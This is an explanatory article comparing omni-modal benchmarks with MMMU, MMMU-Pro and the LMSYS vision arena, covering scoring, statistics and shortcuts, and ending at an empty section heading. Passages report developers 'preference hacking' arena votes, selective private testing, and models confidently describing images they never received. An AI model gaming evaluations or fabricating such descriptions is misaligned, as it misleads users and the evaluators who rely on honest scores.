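# Benchmarks that combine text, image, audio and video, compared with vision-language benchmarks such as MMMU and LMSYS-Vision

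## The models, the benchmarks and the basic terms

A multimodal benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for measuring how well an AI model handles more than one *modality*, or form of information (text, image, audio or video). The best-known ones, MMMU and the vision arena of the research group LMSYS, use only text and images. Many current models also accept audio and video, and since 2024 several research groups have built benchmarks that include them.

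A *vision-language model* takes text and images, sometimes with silent frames from a video, and answers in text. One example is Gemma 4 26B, a Google model from April 2026. Google Cloud's product page, *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*, lists text, documents and images as inputs and text as output. An *omni-modal model* takes text, visual input and audio together. One example is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists text, images, audio and video as inputs. A model's size doesn't reliably indicate its class, since the small Gemma 4 models accept audio but the 26B model does not.

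Names for the second class vary. *OmniBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "omni-language models" and requires that such a model process at least three modalities simultaneously. *Omni×R* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "omni-modality language models", and *OmniDrop* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the name to "Omni-LLMs". The word "simultaneously" matters because a model that accepts a photograph and a recording only in separate requests cannot combine them. The definition does not require speech output, though some omni-modal models have it.

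### How images, sound and video reach a model

A language model works on a sequence of *tokens*, small units of input that the model represents as lists of numbers. In text, a token is a short string of characters. According to Google's developer documentation, a token for the Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Pictures and sound need an extra neural network, called an *encoder*, to convert the raw signal into lists of numbers in the same format as those for text. The language model can then process text, pictures and sound as one sequence.

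The software first cuts an image into patches of a fixed size. In the model that *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes, a single matrix multiplication turns each patch into one token, and the encoder later merges neighbouring tokens to shorten the sequence.

Sound takes a few more steps. In Qwen3.5-Omni, an omni-modal model from Alibaba, the software resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements per second and converts it into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder then condenses the columns so that each token represents about 160 milliseconds (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*). The main reason to give a model the recording instead of a written transcript is that a spectrogram keeps tone of voice, music and background noise, which a transcript would drop.

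A model receives a video as a series of still frames, with the soundtrack if it accepts audio. Gemini samples one frame per second by default. To keep picture and sound synchronized, omni-modal models typically divide the clip into short windows, for example two seconds long, and place each window's video tokens next to its audio tokens. The user's question comes at the end of the sequence. Qwen3.5-Omni also inserts timestamps as text, in seconds.

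Images, audio and video take many tokens to process. Google counts 258 tokens for a small image, 32 for a second of audio and 263 for a second of video. A minute of speech therefore takes 1,920 tokens, while a transcript at a typical 150 words a minute would take roughly 200. Park and colleagues report that an earlier Qwen model uses more than 10,000 tokens for a minute of video with sound. Developers reduce these counts by sampling sparsely, and benchmark designers need to know the sampling rate. At one frame per second, a half-second gesture can fall between two frames, and a question about it then measures the sampling rate instead of what the question's author intended.

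A model that accepts two streams, such as audio and video, doesn't necessarily combine them. Park and colleagues compared the vectors for audio and video tokens as they entered the language model and found them in separate regions. The similarity between an audio token and a video token was between 0 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The streams mixed only gradually as they passed through the model's layers. The research was about saving computation, and low similarity at the input doesn't prove that a model fails to combine the streams in later layers. It does mean that the model has to learn to combine them, so this ability is worth testing separately.

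### Two references and two newer tests

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with images that range from charts and maps to sheet music and chemical structures. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, answered about 56% correctly, while college seniors who answered some of the questions in their own subjects scored between 76.2% and 88.6%.

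LMSYS-Vision ranks models by votes instead of scoring them against an answer key. Users of a public website ask two models their own questions about an image and vote for the better reply. In *The Multimodal Arena is Here!*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) published the first ranking in June 2024, comparing nine models using 17,429 votes. They hoped to add other modalities, including video and audio. On 13 March 2026, the ranking, now under a new name, covered 102 models and 694,202 votes (Arena, 2026).

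OmniBench, from September 2024, has 1,142 four-option questions, each with one image and one short recording. Annotators had to write every question so that answering it required information from both the image and the recording.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and the University of Maryland introduced OmnixR, also spelled Omni×R, in October 2024. One part consists of existing text questions that a program converted into images, audio and video. People assembled the other part from educational YouTube videos.

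### Why OmnixR's authors drew the comparison

Chen and colleagues contrast their test with MMMU and LMSYS-Vision because, they argue, existing tests covered one or two modalities, while users freely mix text, images, video and audio. Their example is a calculus lecturer who writes an equation on the blackboard and says "compute the derivative". A student needs both the equation and the spoken instruction to know what to do. They describe MMMU as measuring expert perception and reasoning over pairs of text and image, and LMSYS-Vision as measuring how well a model follows instructions about an image. Neither covers questions like the lecturer's, which combine speech with an image.

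A second reason was an inconsistency in Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved a mathematics problem presented as text. When the same problem was presented as an image, it produced reasonable working but a wrong answer, and with audio or video it produced a wrong answer and no working. A benchmark that presents each question in one fixed form cannot reveal this kind of inconsistency, however hard its questions are.

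Chen and colleagues are clearly right about the gap in coverage, and Li and colleagues had made much the same complaint a month earlier when they introduced OmniBench. But because OmniBench already existed, the claim that existing tests stopped at two modalities is a little too strong. Chen and colleagues themselves describe OmniBench as a test of text, vision and audio, and distinguish their own work by its emphasis on reasoning and its program-made questions. They give examples of users' habits but no usage figures. MMMU scores may also still be a useful guide, since a model that does well on MMMU might also do well with sound. We can only find out by comparing results across benchmarks.

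In 2024, few models could take the new test in full. Of the three model families that Chen and colleagues tried, only Gemini accepted audio through its programming interface. OpenAI had presented GPT-4o as omni-modal, but outside testers could not send it audio through its programming interface and could send at most 250 video frames. A benchmark result depends on what testers can send to a model, which may be less than what its developer says it can take in.

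### Reading a score

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It means little without the *chance level*, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and 10% on questions with ten. Yue and colleagues measured random guessing at 23.9% on MMMU's main test set, where about 6% of the questions have no answer options.

Guessing distorts comparisons between benchmarks whose questions have different numbers of options. If a model works out some answers and guesses the rest, an accuracy of 40% means that it worked out a fifth of the answers on four-option questions, but a third on ten-option questions. A model can also score below chance. AnyGPT, an open model, scored 18.0% on OmniBench, and Li and colleagues report that some open models had trouble following the instructions when given an image and a recording together. Such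 a low score probably reflects unusable answers at least as much as poor understanding.

Every accuracy also carries a margin of error, because the questions are a sample from all the similar questions that someone might have asked. With *p* for the accuracy, written as a fraction, and *n* for the number of questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A score of 70% on 100 questions therefore has a margin of about 9 points in each direction. On 1,142 questions, the size of OmniBench, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so results for small sub-categories are much less certain. OmniBench has only 15 questions on counting and quantity, and at 50% correct the margin there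 is about 25 points. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so the true margin is usually wider when several questions are about the same video clip. The formula also does not account for mistakes in the answer key.

A *modality ablation* is a second run of the test with one modality removed, to see how much accuracy depends on it. Li and colleagues did this with OmniBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 42.9% with image and audio together, 27.9% with the audio alone and 26.1% with the image alone. Drops of 15 points or more are far outside the margin of error and leave the model close to the 25% expected by chance, so it was evidently using both sources. Video-SALMONN, an open model, scored 35.6% with both, 35.9% with the audio alone and 34.9% with the image alone. These three scores are statistically indistinguishable, so the model did not get above chance by combining picture and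 sound. This can't be seen from the 35.6% score alone.

*Contamination* means that test questions have appeared in a model's training data, so a correct answer may come from memory. Chen and colleagues first planned to convert GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but dropped it when Gemini 1.5 Pro scored over 99% on the text version. They worried that in multimodal testing, a model might catch only a fragment of a spoken question, match it to one from its training data and give the memorized answer, which would look like successful listening. The 99% score doesn't prove contamination, since a capable enough model would reach it anyway, but it was a sensible reason to choose another source. They turned to MMLU-Pro, a set of harder ten-option questions that came out after the Gemini version they were testing. This protection weakens over time, because questions published in mid-2024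 have had more than two years to enter the training data of late-2026 models.

*Saturation* is the point at which the leading models score so high, and so close together, that a benchmark no longer separates them. MMMU-Pro, the harder successor to MMMU, is saturated. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard were all from Anthropic, with 90.6%, 89.9% and 89.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases. It puts the standard deviation of a score at about 1%, which gives a margin of roughly 2 points, more than the 1.3 points between first and third place. Newer models also score close together. In November, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* had GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the strong ones. MMMU-Pro also contains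 no sound, so it doesn't measure how well a model understands audio.

Anyone who chooses, builds or judges a benchmark for omni-modal models needs to know what it tests, how its makers produced the questions, and what conclusions a score on it can support.

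## Testing knowledge and reasoning on images: MMMU and MMMU-Pro

Yue and colleagues built MMMU to measure progress towards AI that works at the level of skilled adults in many fields. Most earlier image benchmarks covered everyday scenes or school science, so the team used university material. They kept the common degree subjects in which images regularly carry useful information, and excluded law and linguistics because too few of their questions include images. The remaining 30 subjects range from music and history to pharmacy and electronics, and about half of the questions are in engineering and science.

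### How students assembled the questions

More than 50 university students, including some of the paper's authors, collected questions in their own subjects from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary. To limit contamination, the team advised them to prefer questions whose answers were given elsewhere, such as at the back of the book. This makes a question and its answer less likely to appear together in a model's training data, though both may still be in it.

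The students gathered about 13,000 questions. The authors then removed duplicates, corrected formatting and typing errors, and rated every question for difficulty. They discarded roughly 10% as too easy, leaving 11,550. None of these checks tested whether a question could be answered without its image, which later turned out to matter.

The images fall into 30 types, including photographs, paintings, tables, medical scans and comics. They can appear before, within or after the text, and about 7% of the questions have more than one. Most questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, and the rest ask for a short answer such as a number. A program extracts the final answer from the model's reply. If it finds none on a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random, so unusable replies score at chance on average.

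Yue and colleagues set aside 900 questions, 30 per subject, as a validation set, and many published scores cover only these. A score of 70% on 900 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points. Three final-year students per subject answered the 30 questions in their own field, with textbooks but without the internet. The human scores on the 900 questions range from 76.2% to 88.6%, with a middle result of 82.6%. No student answered all 900, and the 88.6% apparently combines the scores of the top student in each subject.

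### One question taken apart

One sample question in Yue and colleagues' paper comes from electronics. It shows a transistor circuit and asks for V_CE, the voltage between the transistor's collector and emitter terminals. The text adds only that V_BE, the small voltage between the base and the emitter, can be neglected. The question has no answer options, and the correct answer is 3.75 volts.

*Reading the image* means finding four values and seeing where each belongs: supplies of 10 and 5 volts, a 5-kilohm resistor on the collector side and a 4-kilohm resistor on the emitter side. A model that swaps the two resistors will get 6 volts, even if it knows the electronics well.

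Turning the diagram into equations requires *subject knowledge* that is not in the text or the diagram. Neglecting V_BE puts the full 5 volts across the emitter resistor, and the collector current is practically the same as the emitter current.

*Reasoning* then takes two steps:

I_E = 5 V / 4 kΩ = 1.25 mA

V_CE = 10 V − (1.25 mA × 5 kΩ) = 3.75 V

The marking program checks only the final answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part failed. To find the causes, Yue and colleagues had experts review 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes. The experts attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Most of the others came from misunderstood text or refusals, and 2% were errors in the benchmark's own annotations. Misreading and missing knowledge can be hard to tell apart. In one computer-science diagram, GPT-4V identified the double circles but not their meaning,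 an "accept state", and the experts counted this as missing knowledge.

Nobody can solve the circuit question without the diagram, since the text contains no numbers. But that isn't true of every question in MMMU.

### From MMMU to MMMU-Pro

In 2023, the text-only version of GPT-4 scored 33.8% on MMMU's main test set without any images, about 10 points above chance. A year later, *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, reported that stronger text-only models could answer some questions quite easily. One example is a history question that asks who most supported the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". The text-only Llama 3 70B identified the Grange as a farmers' organization and chose "Western farmers". Another question asks for the labels on a figure of a virus infecting a bacterium. The model replied that it could not see the image,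 then picked the only option that lists the stages in their standard order.

The team changed the benchmark in three steps.

1. **Filtering.** Four open text-only models attempted every question ten times each, without the image. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. The team excluded questions that at least three of the four models could answer, and drew 1,800 from the rest, 60 per subject.
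2. **More options.** GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them in two rounds, raising the usual number of options from four to ten. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.
3. **Screenshots.** Annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a screenshot or photo of it, with varying fonts, sizes and backgrounds. The model receives this one picture and no separate text.

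The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the screenshot score. These were the 2024 results for some of the models, in per cent:

| Model | MMMU (validation) | Filtered, 4 options | 10 options | Screenshot | MMMU-Pro score | Total drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
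| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 65.8 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 18.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 9.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and VILA mark the two ends of the range, 16.8 and 26.9 points.

Filtering lowered these five models' scores by only 4 to 5 points. The comparison is rough because 577 of the 1,730 questions come from the validation set in the first column. The filter was also lenient, because a question could stay in even if two of the four models answered it reliably.

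The extra options lowered scores more, by 8.7 to 15.4 points across all the models tested. Part of the drop comes from guessing, which succeeds less often with ten options than with four. If GPT-4o worked out some answers and guessed the rest, its 64.7% on four options means that it worked out about 53%, and it should have scored 59% on ten options. It scored 54%. Guessing therefore explains a little over half of the 10.7-point drop, and the remaining 5 points must have another cause. Yue, Zheng and colleagues noticed that models often choose the option closest to their own result, which is wrong more often when the list contains more near misses.

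The effect of the screenshots varied most, with drops ranging from about 4 points to 21.8 for VILA, which scored barely above chance. Misreading the text may explain part of the drop, but not all of it. When asked to transcribe the questions, LLaVA-OneVision-72B was almost as accurate as GPT-4o mini (87.8% against 89.6% similarity), yet it scored 24.0% on the screenshots, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o mini. Telling models to write out the question before solving it made little difference to most of them, including GPT-4o, which went from 49.4% to 49.7%.

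MMMU-Pro also reports human scores of 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4%, but these are estimates because no one took the new test. The team took the students' old answers to the 577 shared questions and kept the result wherever a student had written out a solution. For the others, they simulated a guess among the larger set of options. They also assumed that people do just as well from a screenshot, and that someone who has solved a problem won't choose an extra wrong option. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but no measurements support them.

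### Where scores stand in late 2026

The latest scores, 88 to 89% for the leaders on Artificial Analysis' list and up to 90.6% on Vals AI's, are easy to misread. Vals AI ran only the filtered questions with four options, not the ten-option version or the screenshots, so its 64.0% for a later version of GPT-4o is close to the 64.7% in the table's four-option column. Comparing the 90.6% with GPT-4o's official 51.9% therefore overstates two years of progress. The like-for-like gain, from 64.0% to 90.6%, is still large.

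Twenty models on Vals AI's list score between 86.5% and 90.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 87.5%, so ten months of new releases added about 3 points. The leading models appear to be about level with the best human experts, who scored 88.6%. Vals AI says the leaders have slightly surpassed the experts, but the 2-point lead is within the combined margin of error.

Some of the last 10% may be unreachable because the questions are faulty. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 vision-language benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. They found 695 that none of 12 models ever answered correctly. People who checked these found 27.8% defective, for example because the official answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the marking program could not recognize a correct reply. As models improve, such questions account for a growing share of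 the answers marked wrong.

### How much models can answer without the image

MMMU-Pro's filter used open models from 2024, and newer models have broader knowledge. Several groups have since tested leading models with the images removed, a method called modality ablation.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice validation questions in the original MMMU without seeing the images. Two years earlier, GPT-4V had scored 56.8% on the validation set with the images. Yuan and colleagues found that five small models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 51.2% on MMMU from the text alone.

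The main measurement of how well models can answer MMMU-Pro questions without the images comes from Stanford. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the 1,730 questions with four options, without the images and without telling them anything was missing. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without the images and 76.0% with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6% and 68.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro 44.6% and 81.0%. After a correction for lucky guesses, the models worked out between a quarter and a third of the questions from the text alone, even though MMMU-Pro's makers had tried to remove such questions.

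Asadi and colleagues emphasize that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. This comparison is misleading for MMMU-Pro, because guessing alone would score about 25%. Above that baseline, GPT-5.1 gained 23 points from the text and another 28 from the images, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 and 36. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from the text than from the images. The true gains from images were probably larger, since Vals AI measured accuracies of 81 to 88% with images for versions of the same three models on the same format.

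The Stanford team then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left 428, a quarter of the total. Lucky guesses could explain most of the loss. If every question needed its image and the models guessed independently among four options, at least one of them would still be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the number of questions left as a measure of the benchmark's quality. The models' scores on those 428 questions with the images restored are more informative. They scored 67.1%, 68.2% and 72.8%, and since none of them had answered any of these questions correctly without the images, they were clearly getting a great deal from the pictures.

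The wording of the request also affects scores. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Without this notice, it did better in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and worse in 5. Benchmark designers who test for shortcuts by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some of them. In a separate test, models without an image often described one anyway, confidently and in detail, which the researchers call a "mirage".

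#### Knowledge, patterns or memory

A model may answer correctly without using the image by relying on knowledge of the subject, regularities in how people wrote the questions and options, or questions memorized from its training data. Asadi and colleagues suspect hidden patterns and leaked questions, and report that merely mentioning a dataset's name raised accuracy.

Brown and colleagues tested the second explanation. They trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from four fifths of MMMU's validation set, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every multiple-choice question. If the wording followed exploitable patterns, the model should have learned them. The training raised the score by 17.9 points on a benchmark with template-made questions about indoor scenes, but lowered it by 0.7 points on MMMU. The share of MMMU questions answered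 correctly, a cruder measure, rose by 5.4 points, about the same as on a benchmark already screened for such shortcuts.

Patterns are therefore unlikely to explain most of the success without images on MMMU, although a larger model might find subtler ones. Brown and colleagues attribute this success to knowledge from earlier training. Their method can't distinguish general knowledge of plant diseases from memory of a particular exam question about them, because memories of individual questions would not carry over from one part of the test to another.

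Subject knowledge surely explains much of it, because people can do the same. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people answer 1,000 MMMU questions with either the image or the question text hidden. One question asks which pest is damaging a rose bud. The image shows a cluster of aphids, but someone who knows about roses would pick aphids from the list without seeing the photograph.

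How far scores fall without images also depends on the questions. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart of MMMU, reports that Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 45.2% to 20.4% without them. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro still reached 64.0% without the images. MMMU-style questions may or may not require the images, so each new set of exam questions needs to be tested without them.

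### What a high score supports

A score near 90% on MMMU-Pro is good evidence that a model can answer exam questions about still images in many university subjects, at roughly the level of strong final-year students. The 428-question result shows that this ability includes using the images. The score is weaker evidence of how well a model sees, because subject knowledge can make up for weak vision. When Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one open model on MMMU, using a larger language model raised the score more than adding the images did. An evaluation of vision should therefore include a second run without images, and consider the difference between the two scores as well as the original score.

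To make saturated benchmarks useful again for comparing the top models, Yuan and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from the text alone, questions that nearly all models got right, and defective questions. This left only 15.7% of MMMU's questions. On the remaining questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.2% and GPT-5 scored 60.9%, a gap of 9.3 points compared with 7 on Vals AI's list. Selecting difficult questions tends to widen gaps, so this doesn't show that the smaller set measures vision better.

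MMMU doesn't test listening or following events over time, and filtering its questions cannot change that. One of its music questions shows four intervals in notation and asks which is constructed incorrectly. A model can answer correctly without being able to recognize any of the four when someone plays them. Still images also cannot test whether a model can follow events in time, which is why a related benchmark, Video-MMMU, uses videos. Because all the evidence in MMMU is text or images, a model never has to match something it hears to something it sees.

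## Ranking vision models by user votes: the LMSYS vision arena

The vision arena ranks models by users' votes instead of an answer key, so it can include requests that have no single right answer. LMSYS started the arena with text-only chats in 2023. By the time *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the method, the site had more than 240,000 votes. LMSYS added images in June 2024. The project has since left LMSYS and become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

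### From an upload to a vote

The site was free and required no registration, according to *VisionArena*, a study of the arena's data by Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024). When a user attached an image to the first message, the software picked two vision-language models and showed their replies side by side, without naming the models. The user could ask follow-up questions before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both bad". Each of these contests is called a *battle*. A conversation could contain only one image, according to the supplement to *VisionArena* (2025).

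The conversations that Chou and colleagues published at the launch show how different the requests can be. One user uploaded a logo and asked for a rating. GPT-4 Turbo gave it 8 out of 10 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it 3, and neither rating is right or wrong. Another user uploaded a shape puzzle and asked for the correct answer. Claude 3 Opus chose D and GPT-4o chose E. The puzzle has a right answer, but a user who has to ask may not know it and can then only vote for the more convincing explanation.

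The operators discard some votes before calculating the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists filters for heavily repeated prompts, for conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, and for users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In September 2025 the operators also began removing image-generation requests, which had got into the vision data even though the models in that arena could only reply in text.

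### How votes become scores

A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, avoids this by giving each AI model a single strength, β, and assuming that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The software uses logistic regression to find the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

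The operators then convert the strengths to a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess. With *s* for the published score, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

In June 2024, GPT-4o had 1226 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 1171, a difference of 55:

1 / (1 + 10^(−55/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.729) ≈ 0.58

GPT-4o should therefore win about 58% of its battles against Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ties counting as half.

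The launch post writes this formula with *e* instead of 10, which would make the result 53%. The base changes the result more when the gap is wider. GPT-4o led Claude 3 Haiku by 226 points, which means a win rate of 79% with base 10 but 64% with base *e*.

The leaderboard almost certainly used base 10. The launch post refers readers to the arena's notebook for the calculation. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces a scoring function from an arena notebook, with the base set to 10 and the scale to 400. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the text ranking, also specifies base 10. But LMArena's later *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes multiplying the strengths by 400 and adding 1000, which taken literally would mean base *e*. The code is better evidence than a passing description, and the *e* in Chou and colleagues'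 launch post is probably a slip, though it is still there on the renamed site.

Scores also have margins of error. The operators originally estimated them by *bootstrapping*, which meant repeatedly drawing a new random sample from the votes, recalculating the scores and looking at how much they varied. GPT-4o's margin was 7 points in each direction, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 10 up and 6 down. The true win rate was therefore probably between 56% and 59%, a small but real advantage.

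### What users ask, and whether experts agree with them

*VisionArena* includes 30,000 battles between 17 models, with votes from about 14,000 users in 90 languages. An earlier site, WildVision, used the same method and released about 10,000 battles.

Most of the questions in *VisionArena* require the model to read text in the image. Many are about homework, diagrams or code, while medical images and help for people with impaired vision are rare. The overall ranking depends on this mixture because each model gets a single strength score, which cannot show that it is good at one task and poor at another. InternVL2 26B, an open model, ranked ninth overall, but seventh for captions, eleventh for homework and fourth for conversations in Chinese. If users started asking different questions, the overall order could change even if the models stayed the same.

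To test whether the votes were more than noise, Chou and colleagues had four PhD students judge 516 of the English-language battles. The ranking based on the students' choices correlated at 0.87 with the ranking based on users' votes, where 1 would mean the same order.

Three of the students also judged a shared set of 100 battles. Leaving out ties, users agreed with the students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. Random votes would agree 50% of the time when ties are excluded, so users clearly weren't voting at random. With so few battles, the difference between 72% and 77% is too small to show that users are worse judges than the students.

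However, the students also voted for the answer they preferred, so agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either was right. A fluent but wrong description that persuades both groups raises the agreement figure.

Collecting enough votes on a new model takes days or weeks, so the team also made an automatic substitute, VisionArena-Bench. It has 500 user prompts, and GPT-4o compares each model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The resulting ranking of 16 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the arena's ranking, compared with 0.80 for WildVision-Bench, a similar test based on WildVision's data. Part of this advantage is expected, because VisionArena-Bench's prompts came from the arena itself.

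### Longer answers win more votes

Users may prefer an answer for its length or layout. To measure this, Chou and colleagues added a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here *z* is the normalized difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and the coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The regression estimates γ and the models' strengths together. A positive γ for length means longer answers win more often than those strengths alone would predict.

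Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.27 overall and 0.46 for captions, which are general descriptions of an image. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit difference in *z* would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57% overall, and to 61% for captions. Bold text, lists and headers mostly had little effect.

| Type of request | Effect of length (γ) | Votes for "both bad" |
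|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.46 | 11.3% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 14.2% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 18.5% |
| Reading text | 0.25 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 29.4% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 31.1% |

In these six categories, answer length mattered most where users rarely rejected both answers. Chou and colleagues suspect that when both models describe an image adequately, users choose between them by style. Requests to identify something in the image fit this pattern less well, with a coefficient of only 0.17 for length, compared with 0.25 for the number of specific names in an answer.

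After an adjustment for style, InternVL2 and Reka Flash, which give unusually long answers, ranked lower in most categories, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked higher. Chou and colleagues suggest that some developers may have engaged in "preference hacking", training their models to give long or well-formatted answers to win votes. But a longer caption may also win because it contains more useful detail, and in that case adjusting for length removes credit the model deserves. Both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings are useful, and a model that does well in only one of them needs a closer look.

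### Tuning for the arena, and the operators' response

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that the entry was customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, added the public version and changed their rules. In an interview that Willison also quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

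Private testing is a broader problem, which Singh, Nan and colleagues raised in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A developer can enter several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and publish only the best one. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, by luck alone.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), still allow developers to test several versions privately. If a developer releases one, its score remains "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough new votes. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, since the luck won't carry over to the new votes. It doesn't help when voters really do prefer a version that is no more accurate, because the new votes will confirm its lead.

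Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. In *VisionArena*, Chou and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100,000 arena conversations with stronger models. It did better than Meta's own instruction-trained version on WildVision-Bench, scoring 56.9 against 47.2, but worse on MMMU, scoring 43.0% against 50.7%. So one model can be more appealing than another but worse at answering exam questions. This is a single comparison, and the two models' training differed in many ways, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

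Since March 2026, Arena's operators have turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and they have also found two biases in these battles. Users tended to favour the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that gave the earlier replies. Arena now corrects the vision scores for both biases by adding terms to the formula, much as Chou and colleagues did for style.

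In July 2026 Arena acknowledged that votes may miss factual errors because checking claims by hand is slow. It introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking, which has a default weight of 25%. User preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. The ranking covers text and search but not vision, and extending it to vision would be difficult because the fact-checking only works for claims it can verify on the web.

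Another conversation from the launch post shows why. A user uploaded a photo of a car's dashboard and asked how fast the engine was turning. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both answered roughly 1,650 revolutions per minute, and both agreed when the user said the needle was at 1,000. When the user asked whether they were sure, Claude changed its answer to about 1,500 and GPT-4o said the engine was off. Someone has to look at the photo to check where the needle was pointing, because no website has the answer.

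A high score in the vision arena is good evidence that users like a model's replies to the kinds of images they upload, which helps in choosing a general-purpose assistant. Choosing a model to read gauges or medical scans requires a test with known answers.

### The arena in 2026

The vision ranking had 532,681 votes in Arena's October 2025 standings and gained about 160,000 more by 13 March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro then ranked first, according to CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results. Arena's table for that day lists three Google models and one OpenAI model in the top four. Only 14 points separated first from fourth, so the leader would be expected to win 52% of battles against the fourth-placed model. Given the margins of error, the leader's true rank could have been from first to fourth.

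The March vision ranking is out of date because Arena added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists more additions on 19 November to several rankings, including vision.

The mix of questions may also have changed. When a user uploads an image in the text arena, the site now switches to the image-editing arena. Users who want a model to interpret the image have to switch back, so some who would once have voted on vision models may no longer do so.

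Users still cannot submit audio or video for models to interpret, although the team hoped in 2024 to add both. According to Arena's upload instructions, updated on 20 October 2026, battles accept three image formats and PDF files. The video leaderboards on Arena (2026) rank models on generating or editing video, not on understanding it. An omni-modal model can enter the vision arena, but its score there does not measure how well it understands speech.

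## Deciding what combining modalities should mean in a test

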